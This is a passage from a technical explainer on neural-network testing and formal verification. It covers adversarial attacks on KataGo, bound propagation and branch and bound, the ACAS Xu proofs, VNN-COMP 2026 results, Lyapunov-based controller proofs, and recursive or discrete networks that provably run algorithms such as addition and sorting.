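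The defences did increase the computing power needed to find attacks, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, but in their alternating scheme, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether KataGo's later training has removed the weakness.

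### What a test can establish

One lost game refutes the claim that KataGo beats every amateur-level player, but no number of wins could have proved it, because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions and the ones that lead KataGo to lose rarely occur in normal play. A failed search for attacks is better evidence than a long run of ordinary wins, but its value depends on who searched and how hard. For example, the version of KataGo produced by nine rounds of training had a good record against eight earlier adversaries, but a separately trained adversary still beat it.

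A failed test also counts only against the whole system as tested, including its prompt, harness, tools and search budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% showed that the model mostly failed to learn the games when the harness kept deleting its working, not that it was unable to learn them. A language model that loses track of the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks may still write a program that solves it for any number of disks. Ruling out failures that no test has found requires a proof about the network itself.

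## Proving properties of a trained network

Once training has fixed a network's weights, the network is a mathematical function, so people can prove statements about it. These statements usually have the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition", where the region might be every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof of such a statement or for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. Most verifiers treat inputs as real numbers, so even a small region contains infinitely many inputs, and testing can't cover them all.

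### A small proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has the same range, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it adds the largest value of each term even though no single input makes both terms positive.

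Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU returns 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first ReLU returns 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and, if they are too loose, either splits the region or separates the two cases of some ReLU, then computes new bounds for each part. It drops a part once the bounds prove the claim there, and stops if it finds a counterexample. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample to the claim that $y$ never exceeds 0.9, because it gives $y = 1$.

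Tighter bounds save splits. Many verifiers enclose each ReLU between straight lines instead of using a plain range. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. With $z = x_1 - x_2$, this gives

$$y \le \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the claim without any split. The two $z$ terms cancel because the formulas record that both ReLUs depend on the same difference. In deeper networks the gaps between the ReLUs and the lines add up, so the best verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound.

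Interval bounds are sound because they include every value the network can produce, but they are not complete because they can fail to prove a true claim. For ReLU networks, splitting the region until every ReLU is restricted to one of its two cases makes the method complete. The network is then linear on each part, so standard methods for linear problems settle the question exactly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes a description of one such verifier, PyRAT, whose developers say that it always reaches a true or false verdict on ReLU networks "given enough time".

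### Why the time can run out

A network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) combinations of cases. A well-designed verifier can skip most of them, but probably not always. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so, like vertex cover, it has no known method that is fast in every case.

Their argument turns another such problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause offers three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes $1 - C$. If the three alternatives have the values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, then

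$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for all $n$ clauses and add up the results. The total reaches $n$ only if every clause holds, so a verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches $n$ can solve 3-SAT.

The construction also has to rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, but the published proof contains a slip in this step. For each input $x$ and a small number $\epsilon$, Katz and colleagues compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon)$ and require the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. At $x = 0.5$ the result is 0, which meets the requirement, and so does the result for every other value between 0 and 1. Requiring $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ to be 0 would exclude them, because that expression is the distance from $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1.

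*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also proves a polynomial bound that an earlier argument for membership in NP had lacked, so the NP-completeness theorem holds. A bound of this kind is necessary because a counterexample with too many digits can't be checked quickly.

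### Advice for aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

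Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It temporarily allows violations of ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only if repeated repairs fail. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often determined whether each remaining ReLU was active or inactive.

For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved two properties that forbid the advice "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. This took about 11 hours in total. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or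 "weak left" again, but it advised neither. This confirmed a discrepancy with the table that simulations had also revealed.

A further property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Thirty-five networks sometimes broke this rule because they tended strongly to repeat their previous advice, but the researchers decided that the networks were acceptable. A counterexample shows that a network does not meet its specification, and a person still has to decide which one to change.

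Verifiers have become much faster since then. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, with a time limit of just under two minutes per problem.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned zero, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each set scored 100.

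| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, computes linear bounds on graphics processors, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten them, and uses branch and bound when they aren't tight enough. The runner-up is more surprising. Two people at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in about two months by having an AI coding assistant write it, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8.

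The solved shares vary widely between sets:

| Problem set | Weights per network | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| Image classifiers trained for verification | not listed | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
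| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

The number of weights in a network is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGGNet16 set has only 18 problems, in which between one and all 150,528 of the image's input values may change. Another set, on indoor photographs, allows camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. If the region of allowed inputs is small enough, most ReLUs stay in one case throughout it, and the verifier has little to split. The Relusplitter set makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute, by rewriting them so that more of their ReLUs can switch between cases.

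The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, compared with about 95% for the ResNets in the earlier table of certificates. GPT-2 Small has more than 1,600 times as many weights as these transformers. They were kept small because verifying them is so difficult, and one standard component was replaced with a simpler one. The set also leaves out images that a basic method could already verify. The shares for this set and for CIFAR-100 therefore describe hard cases and would be higher on ordinary images.

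Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% of test images α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the best network of this kind was provably correct on 35.5% of images, and its accuracy on unchanged images was only 57.2%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems from six such networks. Each proof covers small changes to one test image, so these percentages give only a statistical estimate of the share of new images that would pass.

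### Who checks the verifier

A proof from one of these verifiers is only as reliable as the verifier itself. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A new one called Agate gave the most such answers, 955, at least partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a claimed proof that way. They detect a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and otherwise it earns full points. This matters for the vision transformer set, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. That set's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other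 sets. Its vision transformer result may be a real advance or the product of a bug, and the competition's checks can't determine which.

Two benchmark sets test for this problem. One encodes 3-SAT formulas with known answers as networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. The other hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT received eight of its penalties on the second set, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

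Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Most verification algorithms model networks in real-number arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a small tolerance. For the two-input network, a tolerance of 0.0001 would allow the input (1.0001, 0). Its output of 1.0001 appears to refute the proven claim that $y$ never exceeds 1, so the proof and the counterexample would both count as correct.

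In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input with one fixed version of the software and accepted the counterexample outright if the output also met the conditions exactly. If the output missed by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this is a compromise. The fixed software also rounds, so a borderline result may depend on the order in which a program adds its numbers.

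The same mismatch weakens proofs. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and said their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A proof about real numbers that doesn't account for rounding has the same gap as Bentley's proof of binary search.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

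The ACAS Xu proofs concern individual pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that aircraft following the advice avoid each other. That proof would require a model of how the aircraft move.

Reachability analysis starts from the set of starting states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. The difficulty is keeping the sets from growing much larger than necessary. Suppose a vehicle's position relative to its target is $x$, initially between −1 and 1, a controller outputs $u = -x$, and each step moves the vehicle to $x + 0.5u$. The distance to the target halves at every step. But interval bounds allow any $u$ between −1 and 1 regardless of $x$, so they give a range of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step and about −58 to 58 after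 ten. Tools such as CORA and NNV limit this growth by representing the sets with shapes that record how the quantities depend on each other, as the linear bounds did for the two ReLUs.

A Lyapunov function lets a verifier prove a property of all future steps at once. It assigns every state a number $V$ that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls with each step. In the example, $V = |x|$ works, and a network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The verifier only has to prove that, from every state in a region where $V$ is below some limit, the next state has a lower $V$. The next state is then also in the region, so by induction the same holds at every later step. $V$ is like the variant in a proof that a loop terminates, except that the variant is a natural number, which can't fall forever, while $V$ is a real number and could keep falling but level off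 above zero. A proof that the vehicle approaches its target therefore also needs a minimum rate of decrease, which the example satisfies because $V$ halves at each step.

The competition's quadrotor problems are of this type. A network controls a simulated four-rotor drone that moves in a vertical plane, and training also produced the Lyapunov function $V$. Each of the 80 problems asks for a proof about all states where $V$ lies between two given values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 and found counterexamples for the other 12. PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples for some of those 12 but proved none of the 68.

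These proofs replace the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which keeps the problem simple enough to solve. A proof for the approximation applies to the original equations only if someone bounds the approximation error, and to a physical quadrotor only if the equations also describe it well enough.

In another set of problems, cersyve, the verifier must prove the counterpart of a loop invariant. A network marks a set of states as safe, and the verifier must prove that every state in the set respects the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system out of it. The proof must cover the whole bounded state space, not just the areas around a few examples. The systems have between two and six state variables. The best tools proved the property in six of the 12 problems and refuted it in the other six. Without such a proof, developers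 can enforce safety by overriding dangerous actions while the agent runs.

### Properties that nobody can write down

All these proofs begin with a formal specification. For behaviour over time, engineers often use temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, visit the break room at some point, and never enter the conference room when it is occupied. The formula is short and exact, but it relies on a function that returns whether the conference room is occupied in each state, and a robot with a camera has to work that out from pixels.

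Robustness around one image is easy to specify. The label must stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a given amount. It is much harder to specify that the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one, because nobody has formally defined which pixel patterns show a pedestrian. A precise test for those patterns could largely replace the network. Robustness is a weak substitute, since a network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. If the label must also be correct, a person has to supply it for each image, and the proof covers only those images and versions of them within the pixel limit.

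Several of the competition's problem sets are attempts to specify properties closer to what an image means. In the object detection set, at least one box in the output must still report the original object after small changes to the image. In another set, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from those pictures. The task is to prove that the two distances roughly agree. This property is closer to what a driver cares about, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

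The safeNLP set does something similar for text. Its networks recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers took relevant sentences, generated rewordings meant to preserve their meaning, and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence they drew the smallest box around its versions, and the verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 problems and found counterexamples to the other 662. These results don't directly show how the networks handle language, because a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

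ACAS Xu avoided this difficulty because its inputs were already distances, angles and speeds, and engineers could define good advice in those terms. The proofs take the sensor readings as given. If another network had to find the approaching aircraft in a camera image, the proofs would not show whether it had done so correctly.

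## Learning single steps and extending the proof by induction

The verifiers in the last section have to check whole regions of inputs because their networks take real numbers. A network that receives only a few symbols at a time, and carries nothing else over between steps, has finitely many possible inputs, so a developer can run it on all of them. An ordinary program stores the data and moves the network through it. Induction then extends the result from single steps to inputs of any size, as in the proof for column addition.

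### Recursive traces

Cai, Shin and Song (2017) used this idea in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* to give what they believe was the first proof that a trained network executes a program correctly on every valid input. They started from Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas's Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which a network runs a program by calling smaller programs.

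For addition, the data are stored outside the network on a scratch-pad, a grid with one row each for the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the network receives only the four symbols under the pointers and the name and arguments of the program it is running. The network is an LSTM, which keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state and updates it at every step. It outputs the next program to call and the probability that the current program has finished. If that probability exceeds 0.5, control returns to the calling program. Ordinary code carries out the most basic programs, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer.

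The program ADD1 adds the digits in one column and writes any carry, and LSHIFT moves all four pointers one column to the left. The main program, ADD, has to repeat these two until no columns remain. The network learns these programs from traces, which are complete records of the calls in a correct run.

Whenever one program calls another, the system stores the caller's hidden state and starts the new program with a hidden state of zero. Reed and de Freitas used traces in which ADD calls ADD1 and LSHIFT in a loop. Cai and colleagues changed the traces so that ADD calls ADD1 and LSHIFT once each and then calls itself. Both versions write the same digits in the same order, but the looping version carries ADD's hidden state through the whole sum, while the recursive version resets it to zero at each column.

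The looping adder was correct at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits, but there was no proof that it would be correct at every length. After 5,000 columns, its hidden state has been updated thousands of times and may have a value that never occurs in a shorter sum. A slow drift could remain harmless for a long time and then change a digit, like the shrinking carry in the adding network. We can only find out what the looping adder does at a new length by running it at that length. In the recursive adder, each call lasts a fixed number of steps and involves only two neighbouring columns, however long the numbers are.

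### The verification set

Let $V$ be the set of all input sequences that the network can receive within a single call. Write $M(i)$ for the network's next output after the sequence $i$, and $P(i)$ for the output of a correct reference program. The statement to prove is

$$M(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in V.$$

If every step so far has matched the reference program, the scratch-pad holds exactly what that program would have written, so the next input sequence is also in $V$ and the next step matches too. By induction, the network's whole run is identical to the reference program's, and any correctness proof for that program also applies to the network.

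To check the statement, Cai and colleagues look for a collection of problems, which they call the verification set, whose runs contain every sequence in $V$. They run the network on all of these problems and compare each step with the reference program. If $V$ is too small, the network may later receive an unchecked input. If $V$ is too large, it contains situations that no valid problem produces and for which the right behaviour may be undefined.

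The verification set for addition has 20,181 problems. Two neighbouring columns contain four digits, which with an incoming carry allow 20,000 combinations, so these presumably make up most of the set. The set covers only pairs of numbers with the same length and no leading zeros, though the researchers say a slightly larger set could cover the other cases. For topological sort, which orders tasks so that each follows the ones it depends on, they used 73 graphs.

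For quicksort, a single list of ten numbers was enough. Quicksort picks one element, moves smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. The network receives only the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current element is no larger than the chosen one and whether the scan has reached the end. Sorting those ten numbers produces every sequence of answers that can occur within a call.

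Redesigning the tasks kept $V$ small. The original version of bubble sort showed the network the values to compare, which made $V$ unnecessarily large, so Cai and colleagues replaced the values with the result of the comparison. They also abandoned an earlier version of quicksort that had done just as well in tests, because its extra functions and observations made $V$ hard to work out.

The proof relies on the code for the scratch-pad, the comparisons and the stack of stored states, and on human reasoning about which sequences belong in $V$. A mistake in that reasoning could go unnoticed, as one did in the lemma about TimSort. However, the check runs the real network on a real computer, so it includes the effects of rounding, provided that the machine always produces the same outputs from the same inputs.

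### What recursion changed in practice

Cai and colleagues trained both versions of quicksort on just four traces of lists with five elements, then tested them on 30 random lists of each length:

| Length of list | Non-recursive | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| 15 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 100% |
| 25 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 100% |

Recursion has to remove every loop whose length depends on the input. Bubble sort repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. When only the outer loop was recursive, the network sorted 23% of three-element lists and no eight-element ones. When the inner loops were recursive as well, it sorted every test list, up to 90 elements long, after training on lists of at most two elements.

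The training sets could be much smaller than the verification sets. The adder trained on 200 traces and then passed all 20,181 checks, so it must have generalised to combinations of digits absent from its training data. Because training did not ensure this, the guarantee depended on checking every combination afterwards.

### Discrete states on graphs

A node in a graph can have any number of neighbours, which makes it harder to keep the number of local situations finite. In many graph networks, each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' messages. This average can take a practically unlimited number of values, and an important message can count for less as the number of neighbours grows.

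Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, use hard attention, which means each node receives a message from only one neighbour. After every step, their network also replaces the numbers describing each node and edge with a state from a fixed, finite set. A node's next state therefore depends only on its current state and one message from a finite list.

Edge lengths can't be reduced to a few states without losing information, so the design stores them separately. For each node, the network receives a marker on the incoming edge with the smallest or largest number. It can also choose among a few operations, such as keeping a number, increasing it by one or passing it along an edge to be added to another number. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm fits this scheme because every distance it computes is a sum of edge lengths.

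Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network on six graph problems, using graphs with at most 16 nodes, and it solved every test graph, including those with 1,600 nodes. Results from the older Pointer Graph Network show why it matters to score whole graphs. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from a starting node, that network got 98.5% of the nodes right in 1,600-node graphs but 0.0% of the graphs entirely right.

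They then verified the trained models' state transitions by hand. They confirmed that the marker always makes an edge more likely to win the node's attention, so that the stored numbers break ties as intended. They conclude from this that the models follow the original algorithms on graphs of any size. The guarantee doesn't cover stopping, because the number of steps came from a run of the original algorithm. The computer's rounding can also affect the sums of edge lengths.

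*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) adapts this design to insertion sort, which takes one element at a time and moves it left past any larger ones. Each element is a node in a chain and has one of six states, which mark roles such as the element being moved and its left-hand neighbour. The network learns when to swap two neighbours and how to pass the roles along the chain. When an element reaches its place, the next round may have to start at a distant node, so an extra "virtual node" gathers information from every link and broadcasts it to the whole chain.

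After training on lists of 16 elements, the network sorted all test lists of 64 and 128 elements. These tests don't amount to a proof, and the virtual node is an obstacle to a proof by enumeration. The node takes a weighted average over all links, so its value can change with the length of the list. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant link's attention score is 8 points higher than every other link's. That link gets 99% of the weight in a list of 16, 92% in a list of 128 and 13% in a list of 10,000. The network may tolerate some dilution, but checking short lists can't establish how much.

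### External memory as a tool

Language models can also work through a long task step by step if they have somewhere to keep the data. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies state space models, an alternative to transformers. A state space model's memory stays the same size however much text it processes, which makes the model efficient but limits how many different answers it can give. A memory of 1,000 bits has about $10^{301}$ possible states, too few for a separate answer to every possible sum of two 302-digit numbers. Malach and colleagues prove that neither writing out intermediate reasoning nor making a single call to an outside tool removes this limit.

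Repeated tool calls do remove it. In their theorem, the tool is a memory with a pointer that the model can move left or right to read and write symbols. It works like the tape of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with finitely many internal states that handles one symbol at a time. The machine's next step depends only on its state and the current symbol. The training examples record these steps, and a simple learner stores each state–symbol pair it encounters with the correct response. Once it has stored every pair that a task uses, it can carry out the task at any length.

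For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the theorem guarantees, with high probability over the training sample, an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ at every length above some threshold. The error rate may not be exactly zero because the training examples may lack some very rare pairs. The proof applies to this table-building learner, not to a neural network.

The experiments used Mamba, a widely used state space model, with ordinary gradient training. After training on numbers of up to five digits, it added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly in tests. Without repeated tool use, it showed little or no length generalisation. On the Tower of Hanoi, the best of ten training runs generalised from eight disks to 12 with 49% accuracy. Mamba's internal memory carries over from step to step, so its perfect addition scores have the same gap as the looping adder's.

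### How much of the algorithm people supply

An obvious objection is that all these systems receive the algorithm in advance, in the form of traces and ready-made operations:

| System | What the network or learner learns | What people supply | Result for inputs of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Which program to call and when to return | Traces of all calls, pointers, some comparisons | Proved for addition and three kinds of sorting |
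| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | Changes of state, choice of neighbour, operations on numbers | The states at each step, markers, the number of steps | Proved by checking every transition |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | When to swap and how roles move | The chain, six states, comparisons, the right result of each step | Tested up to length 128 |
| Malach and colleagues, table learner | Responses to state–symbol pairs | A Turing machine's traces, the memory tool | Proved, with error at most $\varepsilon$ |
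| Malach and colleagues, Mamba | The next piece of reasoning, command or output | Traces, the memory tool | Tested on sums of up to 1,000 digits |

The objection is largely right for practical use. Cai and colleagues needed a correct quicksort both to produce the traces and to check the network, so anyone who only wants a sorted list should run that program. Mylonas and Spyropoulos make the same point about insertion sort and describe their work as a controlled way to study what makes a network follow an algorithm. Veličković and Blundell see a practical benefit in networks because they are more malleable than the original algorithm and can learn new variants of it. But any retraining changes the weights, so the network would have to be checked again, and a new variant would need its own reference program.

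However, supplying the algorithm doesn't ensure that a network learns it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the standard network from CLRS, a benchmark that provides the intermediate steps of classical algorithms as hints, and found that it made little use of them. By step 4, its internal numbers already gave the sorted order for 32 of 64 lists, while insertion sort took at least 14 steps. Their own network sorted no lists, even of the training length, until they also trained the virtual node directly to recognise the end of a round.

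Researchers have tried to reduce the supervision that training requires. Cai and colleagues presented full recursive traces as only one way to teach recursion, and hoped that later systems could learn from partial or non-recursive traces. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks for breadth-first search without showing them the intermediate steps, but none reached a perfect score. A network with $k$ node states tended to use them to record each node's distance from the start, and failed at distances greater than $k$. In one experiment, Malach and colleagues took traces from an existing language model that repaired faulty code, so nobody had to write out the procedure. A Mamba model trained on these traces handled projects larger than those in training better than a comparable transformer did. But this approach left no reference program to which the network could be proved equivalent.

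Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, kept a reference program but hid its internal states. Their network observes which symbol the expert program reads on a grid, what it writes there and where it moves next. It has to work out for itself what to remember, such as whether there is a carry. In the simplest version, the hidden state $h$ changes by a matrix multiplication that depends on the symbol $x_t$ just read:

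$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}.$$

Two more sets of matrices, applied to $h_{t-1}$, score the possible symbols to write and the possible moves, and the network takes the highest-scoring symbol and move. After training on 25 traces of binary addition with at most three digits, it passed tests with 5,000 digits. A decimal version trained on 250 traces made no mistakes when adding two numbers made up of 5,000 nines, which takes about 50 million steps.

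These short traces don't determine the algorithm. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state program that matches the 11-state expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. Training usually didn't produce such false solutions even when the network was large enough to represent them, and the researchers don't yet know why. They also prove that no general method can calculate, for any two such programs, a test length at which agreement would guarantee agreement on all inputs.

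Papazov and colleagues could not simply enumerate this network's inputs, because it never resets its hidden state. Instead, they ran it on random problems, grouped hidden states that lay close together, and merged the groups until each pair of group and symbol led to only one next group. This produced a small program with finitely many states. Kant (2018) had argued in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* that generalisation could not be guaranteed because one can rarely, if ever, extract a concrete program from a trained network. Papazov and colleagues extracted such programs for addition, multiplication and the simulation of Turing machines, and proved by induction that the programs match the experts on every valid input. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and a separate program checks the finite lists of transitions.

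The proofs apply to the extracted programs. They cover the network itself only if its hidden states never leave the groups found in the sample, which the experiments support but don't prove. A user who needs the guarantee can run the extracted program instead of the network. The extracted program partly answers the objection, since nobody supplied its internal states. But the researchers designed each expert by hand, and its visible moves follow the school method digit by digit.

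### Inputs that nobody can list

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work for handwritten digits or recorded speech, because the number of cases to check could be prohibitively large or even infinite. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about $10^{1888}$ forms. They left the question of how to verify such systems to future work.

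## Graph networks trained to run classical algorithms

Cai and colleagues could check every input to a single step because their network received only a few symbols at a time. Distances on a road map are real numbers, so nobody can check every input to a network that computes routes. For such problems, researchers match the network's structure to the algorithm's, which leaves less to learn in training. They then study what success on small graphs proves about performance on large ones.

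### Message passing and Bellman–Ford

A graph network stores a list of numbers at every node. In each round, every node receives a message from each neighbour, combines the messages into one by taking their sum, mean, minimum or maximum, and uses the result to update its own numbers. If $h_v$ stands for the numbers at node $v$ and $w_{uv}$ for the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$, one round of this "message passing" is

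$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big\{M(h_u^{(t-1)}, w_{uv}) : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\big\}\Big).$$

$M$ computes a message, AGG combines the messages, and UPD computes the new numbers. $M$ and UPD are usually small neural networks with the same weights at every node, so the system can run on a graph of any size.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. It starts with 0 at the source and a very large number $\beta$ everywhere else. In each round, every node adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge, and keeps the smallest of these sums and its own current distance. Take a graph with edges A–B of length 2, B–C of length 3 and A–C of length 9, and let A be the source:

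| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| After round 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In round 2, node C receives 0 + 9 from A and 2 + 3 from B, and keeps the smaller value, 5. If $M$ adds its two inputs, AGG takes the minimum, and UPD keeps the smaller of the old and new values, then one round of the network does the same arithmetic as one round of Bellman–Ford. By induction, after $t$ rounds each node holds the length of the shortest route from the source that uses at most $t$ edges.

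### Algorithmic alignment

Keyulu Xu and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic alignment" for this kind of match, in which each learned part of a network only has to imitate a simple step of the algorithm. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* shows that ordinary networks without this structure can also represent shortest-path computation for a fixed number of nodes, so alignment matters mainly because it affects which solution training finds.

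In 2021 Xu and colleagues gave a reason it should help with inputs outside the training range. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so far enough from the training data it continues in a straight line in any direction. They found that trained networks become nearly linear just outside the training range. A network that has learned $x^2$ on inputs from 0 to 10 might continue with a slope of about 20, and would then give about 300 instead of 400 at $x = 20$.

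If a graph network trained to run Bellman–Ford has a built-in minimum over messages, it only has to learn addition, which is linear. If it summed the messages instead, its learned parts would have to recover the smallest message from the total for any number of neighbours, which no linear function can do.

Linear extrapolation is accurate only if the slope is right. Suppose training produced a message of $1.001x_u + w_{uv}$ instead of $x_u + w_{uv}$. The network would be almost exact on short routes, but for a route of 1,000 edges of length 1 it would give about 1,717 instead of 1,000.

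### Scores on the CLRS benchmark

The standard test of such networks is CLRS, which covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. For each problem, the benchmark supplies the answer and the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. Training problems have at most 16 elements and test problems usually have 64. A version with sparser graphs, SALSA-CLRS, goes up to 1,600 nodes.

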